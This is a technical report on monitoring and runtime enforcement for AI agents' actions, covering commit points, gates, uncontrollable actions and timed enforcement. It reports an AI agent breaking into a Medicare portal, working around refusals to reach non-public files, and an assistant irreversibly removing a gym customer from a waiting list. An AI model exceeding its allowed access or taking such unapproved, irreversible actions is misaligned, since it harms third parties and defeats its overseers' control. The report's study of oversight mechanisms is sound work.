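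With only the verdicts "violated" and "undecided", exactly the safety properties meet this definition. An unacceptable finite run of a safety property can never recover, so the monitor can always distinguish it from an acceptable one. With only "satisfied" and "undecided", exactly the guarantee properties meet it. With all three verdicts, both classes meet it and no other properties do. If a property belongs to neither class, some acceptable run can still become unacceptable and some unacceptable run can still become acceptable, and the monitor must return "undecided" for both. With four verdicts, every reactivity property is monitorable, because the monitor always reports whether the run so far is acceptable.

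The relationship between monitorable and enforceable properties therefore depends on the definition of monitorability. The earliest definition in the table, by Mahesh Viswanathan and Moonjoo Kim, covers only the detection of violations.

| Definition of monitorable | Properties that qualify | Relation to the response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and Kim | safety properties whose bad prefixes an algorithm can list | all are response properties |
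| Classical | all obligation properties and some others | the sets overlap |
| Distinct verdicts, with three to choose from | safety and guarantee properties | all are response properties |
| Distinct verdicts, with four to choose from | all reactivity properties | the set includes every response property |

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes monitorability as a spectrum, in which requiring monitors to guarantee less makes more properties monitorable. A monitor with four verdicts does not guarantee that any answer is final. The acknowledgment rule and "eventually always *a*" then both count as monitorable, which leaves the "not monitorable" column of the two-by-two table empty.

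Provisional verdicts are more useful for some requirements than for others. Under the confirmation rule, "currently violated" means that a payment is still waiting for its confirmation, and an employee can contact the bank. Under the settling rule, the verdict on the run *a b a b* changes with every action, and the firm can't use it to predict whether the assistant will settle.

The class of enforceable requirements does not depend on which verdicts a monitor may issue. An enforcer already has to check whether the run so far is acceptable before it decides to release or hold an action. On the run *a b a b*, it could make that check correctly at every step, release its held actions after every *a*, and still let the whole violating run through.

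## When an action cannot be undone

An enforcer that can hold actions back can enforce response properties, but many actions give it no chance to hold them back. Once a payment has reached a fraudster's account or an email has reached a stranger, the enforcer can't take it back, and a monitor's verdict comes too late to prevent the loss. Detection therefore can't replace prevention for such actions, and an enforcer can guarantee fewer requirements.

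### The commit point

The *commit point* of an action is the moment after which nobody can undo its effect on the world. It often comes some time after the assistant calls the tool.

| Action | Typical commit point | What the firm can do before then |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | the last backup copy disappears | restore the file |
| Paying by bank transfer | the bank executes the order | cancel the order |
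| Sending an email | the message leaves the firm's mail server | delete it from the outbox |
| Searching the web for a phrase from a secret file | the query leaves the firm's network | block the query |

The commit point depends on the tool's surroundings. With nightly backups, the firm can restore a file that existed yesterday, but a file that the assistant created this morning and deleted at noon is lost immediately. An assistant may also be able to take an action but not reverse it. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to get its user a place. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and then could not undo the removal.

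### Deciding one step earlier

Suppose a run has reached a prefix u that is not bad, and the next action a would make it bad. A monitor and an enforcer both check whether u followed by a is a bad prefix, but at different times. The monitor checks after the assistant has taken the action, so it can only report the violation. The enforcer checks while the action is still a proposal and has to decide before the commit point. Making the monitor faster wouldn't let it prevent the violation, because even an instant verdict follows the action.

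A monitor could instead warn the firm whenever the next action *might* break the rule. For the cap of 500 euros a day, this warning would never switch off, since a payment of 501 euros is always possible. The warning is useful only if the mechanism can detect which action the assistant is about to take. The mechanism can act on the warning only if it can also stop that action, which would make it an enforcer.

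An enforcer has to decide before an action happens, so it has less information than a monitor. Suppose the assistant must never receive personal data. The content of a file completes the bad prefix, but the enforcer has to allow or block the read before that content is available. A monitor can examine the content afterward. It can also wait for a customer's complaint, or take all night to run a check that an enforcer would have to finish in a second.

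### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), it accessed public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November. The table uses Australian dates; the breach took place on 18 June in US time.

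| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs | at most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

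The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* also reports that the company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Nobody noticed the breach for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone outside the company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

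Faster detection would have let the agency fix the vulnerability sooner, but it could not have undone the disclosure of the files once the server had returned them. OpenAI has since made its detection much faster. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, though still after the hack had happened.

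The harm in the Medicare case appears to have been small. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case also doesn't prove that prevention works. An enforcer can't prevent an action if it covers only some of the paths to it. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface.

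### What detection and prevention cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much recovery matters. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions, and 10 of them are violations that cost $5,000 each.

- With detection alone, a monitor finds all 10 violations and the firm recovers 20 percent of the money.
- With prevention alone, an enforcer misses 5 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 9,990 actions, at a cost of $1 per wrong block. The firm recovers nothing from the violations that get through.

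| Approach | Expected loss from violations | Cost of wrong blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | 10 × $5,000 × 0.80 = $40,000 | none | $40,000 |
| Prevention alone | 10 × $5,000 × 0.05 = $2,500 | 9,990 × 0.02 × $1 ≈ $200 | about $2,700 |
| Both | $2,500 × 0.80 = $2,000 | about $200 | about $2,200 |

If the firm could recover a share r of each loss, detection alone would cost $50,000 × (1 − r). This is less than the cost of prevention alone only if r is above about 94.6 percent. A bank that can reverse nearly every mistaken transfer between its own accounts might reach that figure, but r is close to zero for a disclosed secret.

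Other changes favor detection. Even at 20 percent recovery, detection alone would be cheaper if each wrong block cost more than about $188 instead of $1, because it stopped urgent work. It would also be cheaper at that recovery rate if each violation cost less than about $27. An enforcer may also block much more than 2 percent of actions. One gate in Ray's experiments blocked 78 percent of an agent's calls.

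The calculation makes detection look better than it is because it assumes that the monitor finds every violation immediately and at no cost. In practice, the search can be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents in which its models took unintended actions. Expected losses also don't show the worst case. A firm that one violation could bankrupt should care more about the chance of any violation getting through than about the average loss.

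### What detection is still needed for

Detection makes it possible to hold someone responsible. The Medicare breach led to an apology, a parliamentary inquiry and a government review, none of which would have happened if OpenAI had never examined its old runs. But detection doesn't guarantee consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

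The prospect of discovery can also deter violations. In a simple model, someone who would gain G from breaking a rule, and who faces a penalty F with probability p, has a reason to comply if pF is greater than G. If the gain is $5,000 and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed $25,000. This reasoning applies to the company that deploys an assistant, and much less to an assistant that breaks a rule by mistake. Deterrence also requires the company to report what it finds. In November 2026, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that such reporting would become mandatory in Australia. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the government accepted recommendations for officials to consider reporting requirements, which don't yet create a duty.

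When money can make up for a loss, a record of the violation helps the victim claim compensation. A supplier whom the assistant failed to pay on time can recover the interest, but only if the record shows when the payment was due and what happened to it.

For some requirements, detection is the only option. An enforcer that watches a single run cannot tell whether an assistant copies a secret bit into its messages or always sends the same bit. An auditor with a thousand recorded runs can compare the files with the messages. If they match every time, that is statistical evidence of copying, though not conclusive. The firm can also use the records to find violations that an enforcer missed and correct its checks.

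### Enforcement without holding back or recalling

Ray's July 2026 preprint works out how irreversibility limits an enforcer. The enforcer is a gate that must allow, block or replace each proposed action before the commit point. It can't hold an action for later, and nothing can recall an action it has let through. Ray also requires the gate to leave compliant runs unchanged, with the output matching the proposed actions after every step and not only at the end.

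Under these conditions, a computable gate can enforce a property that permits at least one run if and only if

1. the property is a safety property, and
2. an algorithm can decide whether any given prefix is bad.

Ray's Theorem 1 covers gates that a certain kind of automaton can implement, and a remark extends it to all computable gates. Both versions assume that every check the gate relies on gives the right answer. Ray states the second condition in terms of "good prefixes", meaning all prefixes that are not bad. (For monitors, a good prefix has to settle that the property is satisfied, which is a stronger condition.)

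The confirmation rule is Ray's example of a property that an edit automaton can enforce but a gate can't. Suppose some gate did enforce it, and consider an assistant that pays once and then reads files forever.

1. The gate must let the payment through at once, because the run might turn out to be "pay, confirm, then reads forever", which complies. This step uses the requirement to leave compliant runs unchanged at every step. An enforcer that only had to produce the right output eventually could hold the payment.
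2. The gate makes the same decision whether or not a confirmation will follow. This step assumes that the gate decides from past actions and the current proposal, without knowledge of the future.
3. The gate must let each read through as well, since a confirmation could still come after it. This step uses the fact that the violating run has no bad prefix.
4. The payment stays in the output. This step uses irreversibility, because an enforcer that could recall the payment might still repair the run.
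5. The gate has therefore let out the whole violating run, so it is not sound. This step requires soundness to cover infinite outputs.

The same argument works for any property that isn't a safety property, because some run that violates it has no bad prefix. Letting the gate replace actions doesn't help. Replacing the payment with something different would change the compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would leave the firm in the same position. Random decisions don't help either. The gate must let every compliant run through with probability one, so it also lets each step of the violating run through with probability one.

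Ray's proof has a gap at the last step. Ray defines a gate as sound if its output never contains a bad prefix, but the violating run in the proof has no bad prefix. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would be both sound and transparent for the confirmation rule, so the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite output to satisfy the property, as it does in Ligatti and colleagues' definition. Ray's example also needs a small change. The assistant does nothing after the payment, so the output is finite. The assistant should read endlessly instead, which makes the output infinite.

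For the second condition, the gate itself supplies the algorithm for deciding whether a prefix is bad. We propose the prefix's actions to the gate one at a time. If the prefix has a compliant continuation, the gate must allow every action. If the prefix is bad, the gate must intervene no later than the action that first makes it bad. The other direction works as it does for halting enforcers, except that the gate blocks the offending action and lets the assistant continue.

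Ligatti and colleagues had already shown that even edit automata enforce only safety properties if they must output each action of a compliant run as the target takes it and the target can produce any finite run. Ray explains why that restriction is realistic for AI agents, whose tool calls often can't be undone, and extends the result to actions that carry unlimited data, such as recipients and amounts.

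A firm that has only a gate can still limit its losses under the confirmation rule by adding a safety property. For example, the gate can block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. It can't guarantee that the last confirmation will arrive, but at most one payment is ever unconfirmed. With a limit of 500 euros per payment, the firm never has more than 500 euros at risk from unconfirmed payments. However, the gate also blocks harmless runs in which two payments overlap.

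### Moving the commit point

Whether the firm can hold back or recall an action depends partly on how it sets up its tools, which it can often change. Four common techniques either delay the commit point, provide more information before it, or make up for an action afterwards.

*Staging* applies actions to a copy first. The assistant writes emails to a drafts folder or edits a copy of the database, and a separate release step makes the changes real, so the commit point moves from each action to the release. The assistant immediately gets an answer such as "saved as draft" and can keep working. At the end of the session, the enforcer can check the whole finite run before releasing it, so it can enforce even the confirmation rule, provided the confirmations don't depend on the release.

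Staging also gives a slow monitor time to prevent some violations. Suppose the firm in the calculation above holds every action for an hour, and its monitor catches 60 percent of the violations within that hour. The remaining four violations cost $20,000, or $16,000 after 20 percent recovery. If the delay costs 10 cents per action, the total is $17,000. That is less than half the cost of detection alone, but much more than the cost of an enforcer that decides immediately.

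Staging fails when the assistant needs a real response from outside. It can draft a question to a supplier, but it can't get an answer until someone sends the question. The original may also change while the assistant works on the copy, so the enforcer has to check the assistant's changes again at release. As with any buffer, the changes must be released all together or not at all.

A *dry run* reports what an action would do without doing it. If the assistant proposes to delete all files older than a year, a dry run can list the 4,000 files that would be deleted, and the enforcer can check the list for contracts that the firm must keep. This gives the enforcer some of the information it otherwise lacks, but it doesn't delay the commit point. If someone adds a file between the dry run and the deletion, the list is out of date. Many outside services offer no dry run, and some simulations have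 effects of their own, such as when a tool tests a web address by visiting it and so sends that address to the server.

*Escrow* helps when a confirmation depends on the payment, so that holding the payment back would not work. The assistant pays a third party, the supplier sees the deposit and confirms, and the third party then releases the money. The firm can still get its money back after the deposit, so the commit point moves to the release, which the enforcer can hold until the confirmation arrives. The supplier has to accept the arrangement, and the agreement needs a date on which the money goes back, or a missing confirmation would tie it up indefinitely. Escrow does not protect against a false confirmation.

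A *compensating transaction* lets the action take effect and counteracts it later, as a refund does for a payment. In database design, a *saga* is a series of steps that each have a prepared reversal. If the fourth step fails, the system reverses the third, second and first. If refunds always succeed, an enforcer that can issue them can guarantee that each of the firm's payments is eventually confirmed or refunded. But the enforcer needs a deadline for issuing a refund. If it refunds a payment after three days and the confirmation arrives on the fourth, it has changed a run that complied with the original confirmation rule. The firm therefore has to put the deadline in the rule.

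Compensation works only if the later action restores what people care about. A refund from an honest supplier may do that, except for the fees, but a fraudster won't send one. Other people may also have acted in the meantime. If the gym put the removed customer back on the waiting list after someone else had taken the free place, the list would look right but the customer would still have missed the class.

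Messages and secrets are the hardest cases. The "undo send" button in some email programs works because the program holds the message for a few seconds, which is a form of staging. After delivery, the sender can only ask the recipient to delete the message, and the recipient will still know what they have read. If the message contained a password, the firm can change it to prevent further use, but this doesn't prevent any use that has already happened. A patient's diagnosis or a merger plan can't be replaced in this way, so the enforcer can protect it only by stopping the message before it leaves.

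## When some actions can be seen but not stopped

A halting enforcer or a gate can guarantee a safety property only if it can stop the action that would violate that property. The firm's enforcer can block a payment, but it can't stop the bank from collecting a direct debit or a deadline from passing. Such actions are *observable but uncontrollable*. They appear in the run, but the enforcer can't prevent them, even when they violate a requirement.

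Schneider (2000) gives an early example, a real-time availability policy under which no user may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The time limit makes this a safety property, but the policy's security automaton receives a new input whenever time advances. The enforcer can terminate the target, and someone could even stop a clock, but time keeps passing until the wait exceeds the limit. Schneider concludes that no halting mechanism can enforce the policy.

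If the limit instead counts the target's execution steps, as in the earlier example, the enforcer can still prevent a violation by stopping the target, though the waiting user doesn't get the resource.

### The exact condition

Basin and colleagues worked out in 2012 which properties a halting enforcer can enforce when it controls only some actions, and published a journal version in 2013. They divide the set Σ of all actions into a set C of controllable actions and a set O of actions that the enforcer can only observe. They also fix a set U of runs that can occur, and U must include every prefix of each of its runs. U can express, for example, that time never stops.

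A property P meets their generalized safety condition if

Let U be the set of possible traces, and let O be the set of actions that a mechanism can observe but not stop. The safety condition for a policy P requires every trace in U that violates P to have a finite prefix meeting two requirements. The prefix does not end with an action in O, and it cannot be extended to any trace in U that satisfies P.

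A prefix is "bad" if no continuation of it is both compliant and possible. The set Σ\*·O contains the finite runs that end in an uncontrollable action. So every possible run that violates the property must have a bad prefix that does not end in an uncontrollable action.

Under this condition, the first bad prefix of every violating run ends in an action that the enforcer can stop. Suppose instead that an uncontrollable action breaks the rule and a controllable action follows. The longer run has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action, but by then it is too late for the enforcer to prevent the violation. The condition excludes this case because it also applies to the shorter run that ends with the uncontrollable action. That run violates the property and has no bad prefix that ends in a controllable action.

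Basin and colleagues prove that a halting enforcer can enforce P without altering compliant runs if and only if P meets this condition, the empty run satisfies P, and an algorithm can decide which finite runs have a compliant continuation in U. The theorem also assumes that an algorithm can decide which finite runs are possible. If the enforcer controls every action and every run is possible, the result reduces to the one for truncation automata.

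They test the definition on two policies with similar deadlines. Under the first, nobody may log in for three time units after a failed login. Under the second, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. Each `tick` marks one time unit. The enforcer can stop logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe ticks and failed logins.

| Policy | Violating run | First action that makes the prefix bad | Enforceable? |
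|---|---|---|---|
| No login soon after a failure | fail, tick, login | `login`, which the enforcer can stop | yes |
| Delivery soon after a request | request, tick, tick, tick, tick | the fourth `tick`, which it cannot stop | no |

After "request, tick, tick, tick", a delivery could still arrive in time, so the prefix is not yet bad, but the next tick makes it bad. The enforcer could avoid this by refusing the request, but that would also block the compliant run "request, deliver".

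Whether a policy is enforceable can depend on whether an enforcer can stop a single action or only observe it. In another example, a system that fails must undo all its steps in reverse order before it continues. If it fails again halfway through, it breaks the policy. An enforcer can enforce this policy if it can stop the system at that second `fail`, but not if it can only observe failures.

### How hard it is to check

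Basin and colleagues also found that the difficulty of deciding whether a policy is enforceable depends on the language the policy is written in.

| Specification language | Difficulty of deciding enforceability |
|---|---|
| Finite automata | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic with time bounds | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automata, which add a stack to a finite automaton | undecidable, even if the enforcer controls every action |

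PSPACE-complete problems need memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, but all known algorithms for them can take exponential time. EXPSPACE-complete problems can need memory that grows exponentially. Time bounds make the problem harder because a formula can express a large bound in a few digits. A limit of 1,000 seconds takes ten binary digits to write, but an automaton for it has to count to 1,000.

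These results describe the worst case. If the policy is a safety property given as a deterministic finite automaton, the check for uncontrollable actions is easy. The designer marks every state with no compliant continuation, then looks for an uncontrollable action that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one. In an automaton for the delivery policy, the fourth tick is such an action. If a policy has no such action, the same automaton can run as its enforcer.

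### Blocking harmless actions in advance

Engineers studied a similar problem in factories and other machinery long before anyone applied it to security policies. In *supervisory control theory*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, a supervisor disables some of a system's actions so that the system stays within a specification. Let L be the set of finite runs that the system can produce, K the set of runs that the supervisor should permit, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable actions. Write K̄ for the set of all prefixes of runs in K. Then K is *controllable* if

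K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If a permitted prefix is followed by an uncontrollable action that the system could take, the result must also be permitted. This controllability requirement is closely related to the condition for halting enforcers. A property meets the generalized safety condition exactly when it is a safety property over the possible runs and its prefixes that are not bad form a controllable set.

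The two theories differ when the condition fails. For Basin and colleagues, the policy is unenforceable, because their enforcer must leave every compliant run unchanged. Supervisory control gives up some compliant runs and computes the largest controllable subset of K, which always exists because any union of controllable sets is controllable.

Suppose the firm's account holds 600 euros at the start of the month and must never be overdrawn. The assistant makes payments of 300 euros each, which the enforcer can stop. The landlord can collect 300 euros by direct debit at any time during the month, but at most once, and the enforcer can't stop this. The account is never overdrawn in six of the possible runs.

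| Run so far | Balance | If a debit comes next | Keep the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 600 | balance of 300 | yes |
| pay | 300 | balance of 0 | yes |
| debit | 300 | not possible again this month | yes |
| pay, debit | 0 | not possible again this month | yes |
| debit, pay | 0 | not possible again this month | yes |
| pay, pay | 0 | overdrawn by 300 | no |

The largest controllable subset consists of the first five runs. The enforcer must block the second payment even though the account can cover it, because the landlord's debit could follow. If the landlord doesn't collect the rent that month, the enforcer has blocked a harmless payment.

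Removing one run can force the removal of others, so the computation has to repeat until it finds nothing more to remove. Suppose the insurer can also collect 300 euros once. Then the computation must remove "pay, pay", "pay, debit" and "debit, pay", because another debit could follow each of them. Once "pay, debit" is gone, it must also remove "pay", because a debit could follow it, so the assistant can't make any payments that month.

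Supervisory control usually needs a model of the system. The designer removes the forbidden states from this model, along with the uncontrollable transitions that lead to them. Renard, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* that a runtime enforcer usually works from the property alone and can use memory to hold actions back.

In *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues compared removing a system's forbidden transitions in advance with using an enforcer to drop its forbidden actions at runtime. They proved that, for safety properties, the two resulting systems can perform the same sequences of visible actions, although an observer may still be able to tell them apart by the choices available at each step. The comparison assumes that every action is controllable, so it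 doesn't cover cases like the landlord's debit.

### Enforcement as a game

Enforcement can also be treated as a game between the enforcer and its environment. The environment chooses the uncontrollable actions and may choose the worst ones for the enforcer. The enforcer decides what happens to the controllable actions, and it wins if the requirement holds whatever the environment does. A state is *losing* if the environment can force a violation from there.

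For a safety property, the designer finds the losing states by working backward:

1. Mark every state in which the requirement is already broken.
2. Mark every state from which some uncontrollable action leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.

This version assumes that the enforcer may block any controllable action and never has to take one. If it sometimes has to choose an action, the designer must also mark states in which every available choice leads to a marked state.

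Renard and colleagues describe a shared storage device with four states, which is convenient to model as a game. A user must authenticate before anything else happens, and nobody may write while the device is locked.

| State | auth | lock | unlock | write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | Unlocked | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
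| Locked | Locked | Locked | Unlocked | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the enforcer can control `write` but only observe `auth`, `lock` and `unlock`. The computation begins by marking Violated. It then marks Not authenticated, because a `lock` or `unlock` before the first `auth` breaks the rule and the enforcer can't stop either. It does not mark Locked, because only a `write` leads from there to Violated. In the next round, no uncontrollable action leads from Unlocked or Locked to a marked state, so the computation ends.

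The enforcer therefore can't guarantee the requirement from the start, but it can once a user authenticates, if authenticating is the first action. Renard and colleagues' definitions allow for such cases by requiring soundness only on a chosen set of runs and all their continuations. If someone installed the enforcer where it could also stop `lock` and `unlock`, the Not authenticated state would no longer be losing.

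### Holding some actions while others pass

Renard and colleagues' enforcer can hold back controllable actions, but it must release uncontrollable ones as soon as it receives them. For example, if a user tries to write while the device is locked, the enforcer holds the write until after the next `unlock`.

This can change the order of actions even in a compliant run. Suppose the assistant proposes two payments from the account with one possible debit before a customer deposits 300 euros. If no debit comes, the proposed run "pay, pay, deposit" never overdraws the account. But the landlord might collect the rent, so the enforcer holds the second payment until the deposit arrives and outputs "pay, deposit, pay". Renard and colleagues therefore replace transparency with *compliance*, which requires the enforcer to keep the controllable actions in their original order and to output uncontrollable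 ones immediately.

Uncontrollable actions also change what an enforcer can do about the confirmation rule. The payment buffer described earlier holds both the payment and the confirmation, then outputs them in that order. If the confirmation is a manager's approval that takes effect as soon as the manager gives it, the enforcer can't hold it. If the enforcer then releases the payment after the approval, the formula G (pay → F confirm) requires another confirmation. The firm should write the rule it wants, which is that no payment goes out before its approval. This is a safety property, and the enforcer can prevent violations because it can stop payments.

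Enforcing a response property takes more than avoiding bad states, because the run must return to acceptable states infinitely often. *Runtime Enforcement Using Büchi Games* treats enforcement as a game with this goal. To solve it, the designer first finds the states from which the enforcer can force a visit to an acceptable state. The designer then discards any acceptable state from which the enforcer can't force another such visit, and repeats the calculation with those that remain.

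Under the original confirmation rule, the enforcer can't make the manager approve anything, so it can't force a return from the state where a payment awaits confirmation. It can win only by never releasing a payment.

Solving the game before the system starts leaves the enforcer less to compute at runtime. *GREP* (Renard, Rollet and Falcone, 2018) presents a tool that does this for properties with or without time limits. The tool reads a sequence of actions and, if the requirement can be enforced, modifies the sequence where necessary.

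### Shields

Some systems can't wait while an enforcer holds an action. A traffic light controller, for example, has to produce an output for every input. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for such systems in 2015. At each step, a shield replaces the proposed output if it would break the requirement or lead to a losing state. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their shield can either give the program a list of safe actions or correct an unsafe choice after the program makes it.

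A mechanism that produces outputs needs a different notion of safety from a halting enforcer. Basin and colleagues cite one by Rüdiger Ehlers and Bernd Finkbeiner that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. Checking whether a requirement is a safety property in this sense is harder than the corresponding problem for halting enforcers. It is EXPTIME-complete for requirements expressed as automata and 2EXPTIME-complete for those expressed in linear temporal logic.

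A shield or any other enforcer based on a game is only as reliable as its model of the environment. If the firm's model includes the landlord's debit but omits the insurer's, the enforcer allows the first payment, and the two debits then overdraw the account. A model that allows any number of debits is too pessimistic. It makes even the initial state losing, since three debits would overdraw the account without the assistant paying anything.

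### Stopping an action and producing one

An enforcer may be able to stop an action but not produce it, or produce it but not stop it. Khoury and Hallé distinguish four kinds of action by which of these the enforcer can do. They call an action "controllable" only if the enforcer can do both, whereas this report continues to use the term for any action the enforcer can stop.

| Enforcer's power | Example |
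|---|---|
| Can stop and insert | opening a file |
| Can stop but not insert | sending an email |
| Can insert but not stop | a delay before the system processes a request |
| Can do neither | a clock tick |

To hold an action for later, an enforcer must be able both to block it and to submit it later. If a payment order carries a code that expires after a minute, the enforcer can block the order but can't submit it an hour later. Khoury and Hallé apply this to a rule that limits the use of a resource between its acquisition and release. An enforcer that waits for the release before it outputs anything must be able to block and later submit every action in between.

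An enforcer that can't stop an action can sometimes prevent a violation by inserting a different action. In one of Khoury and Hallé's examples, the action *a* must never occur twice in a row. The enforcer can't stop a second *a*, and nothing can repair a run once it contains "*a*, *a*". But the enforcer can insert some other action after every *a*, before the target takes its next step.

Their general theorem for this kind of enforcer doesn't quite fit the example. The theorem requires the rule to contain a stricter rule that is a liveness property, and no such rule exists here because "*a*, *a*" has no compliant continuation. But the enforcer only needs to be able to repair the runs it might face, each of which is its output so far followed by any one action of the target.

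The firm could use insertion to avoid blocking the assistant's second payment. If the enforcer can transfer 300 euros from a savings account, it can do so before releasing the payment, so that the landlord's debit no longer overdraws the account. The transfer has to come first because the debit could arrive between the payment and a later transfer. The firm also has to accept a run with the extra transfer as equivalent to the one the assistant proposed.

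Khoury and Hallé prove that giving the enforcer more power over an action never makes a property unenforceable. An enforcer that can only observe can enforce just one property, the one that every run satisfies.

### Drawing up an inventory

Before choosing an enforcer, the firm should list every action that can affect the requirement, including other people's actions and the passage of time. The requirement's formula is a good place to start, but it may not include them all. For example, "the account is never overdrawn" contains no reference to the landlord, whose actions can affect the balance.

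| Action | Can the enforcer stop it? | Can it produce a genuine one? | Can it hold it for later? | When can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the assistant | yes | yes, with access to the bank account | yes, until the payment is due | at any time |
| File read | yes | yes | no, the assistant needs the contents to continue | at any time |
| Email with an employee's personal signature | yes | no | no | at any time |
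| Transfer from savings | yes | yes | yes | while the savings last |
| Manager's approval | no | no | no | perhaps never |
| Landlord's debit | no | no | no | at most once a month |
| Clock tick | no | no | no | forever |

Which actions an enforcer can stop depends on where it is placed. Renard and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's spoilers, which reduce lift. An enforcer installed at the spoilers can block a movement that would put the aircraft in an inconsistent state, but it can only observe the pilot's command. Likewise, an enforcer placed in front of an AI agent's tools can control the agent's tool calls but not the actions of outside services.

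Whether an enforcer can control an action also depends on the target. Renard and colleagues count a read as effectively uncontrollable if a later write depends on the value it returns. The enforcer can't delay such a read but could still refuse it, so the inventory should record separately whether each action can be refused and whether it can be delayed.

Each entry needs a test on the running system. To check that the enforcer can stop payments, the firm can have it refuse one and confirm with the bank that no money moved. To check that it can hold them, the firm can delay a payment by the longest expected wait and see whether the bank still accepts it and the assistant still works. The last column also needs evidence, such as a contract that limits the landlord to one debit a month.

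Once the inventory is complete, the firm can look for losing states. For each reachable state, it checks whether any uncontrollable action that could come next would break the requirement, then works backward as in the storage example. If the initial state is losing, the firm has to gain more control, get a stronger limit on what others can do, or change the requirement.

When the firm is unsure about an entry, it should assume the weaker power and the less favorable timing. If it wrongly assumes the enforcer can't stop a payment, it may block some harmless actions or give up on a requirement it could have enforced. But if it wrongly assumes the enforcer can stop the landlord's debit, the account can end up overdrawn despite a proof that this is impossible.

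## Requirements with deadlines and delays

An enforcer can't stop time from passing, but it can often control when an action takes effect. If the firm's database fails when two writes come too close together, the enforcer can hold the second write for a few seconds. Deadlines are harder because delaying a late action doesn't help. The enforcer has to drop the action or, if the requirement is that something must happen by the deadline, make it happen itself in time.

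### Timed runs and timed automata

A *timed run* records the order of actions and the time of each, as in "write at 1, write at 3, write at 10". A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to be above or below a given number, and it can reset clocks to zero. The rule "at least 5 time units between two writes" needs only one clock, x. The automaton permits the first write unconditionally and each later write only if x ≥ 5, and it resets x at every permitted write.

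### An enforcer that only delays

*Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) describes an enforcer that stores actions and releases them later in the same order, but can't drop or insert any. Unlike an untimed buffer, it has to calculate a release time for each action. E(σ, t) denotes everything the enforcer has output by time t when its input is σ. The enforcer must meet five conditions.

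1. It can't recall an action. If t ≤ t′, then E(σ, t) is a prefix of E(σ, t′).
2. It can't release an action before the action arrives.
3. Soundness: if it has output anything by time t, its total output satisfies the property at t or at some later time.
4. Transparency: it outputs the actions in their original order without skipping any, and never shortens the time between two consecutive actions.
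5. It releases each group of actions that completes a compliant output as early as the other conditions allow.

Suppose writes arrive at 1, 3 and 10 under the write-spacing rule. The first goes out immediately. The second has to wait until 6. The third arrives 4 time units after that release, so it has to wait until 11. In general, if aₙ is the arrival time of write n and rₙ its release time, the earliest possible releases are

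r₁ = a₁ and rₙ = max(aₙ, rₙ₋₁ + 5).

The fourth condition, however, delays the third write until 13. The second and third writes arrived 7 time units apart, so the enforcer must release them at least 7 apart. Pinisetty and colleagues mention that one could relax this condition and let the enforcer shorten some intervals. The writes would then go out at 1, 6 and 11. The firm would probably prefer this version, since it has no reason to keep writes more than the required 5 time units apart.

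Soundness is also weaker here than for untimed enforcers, because it allows the output to violate the property temporarily. In one of Pinisetty and colleagues' examples, a server grants a resource and a user returns it. Grants and returns must alternate, and each return must come 15 to 20 time units after its grant. If a grant arrives at time 3 and its return at 13, the enforcer holds the grant until 13 and outputs the return at 28. Between those outputs, the property is violated because the grant has no return. The enforcer has already stored the return and will release it on time, but if the enforcer crashes at 20, the output stays incomplete.

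### When the deadline has passed

Suppose the file also closes for good at time 12, so no write may take effect after that. A fourth write arrives at 13, followed by a read of another file at 14. Delaying the write can't make it comply, and an enforcer that can only delay actions can't skip it either, so it never releases the read or anything that arrives later.

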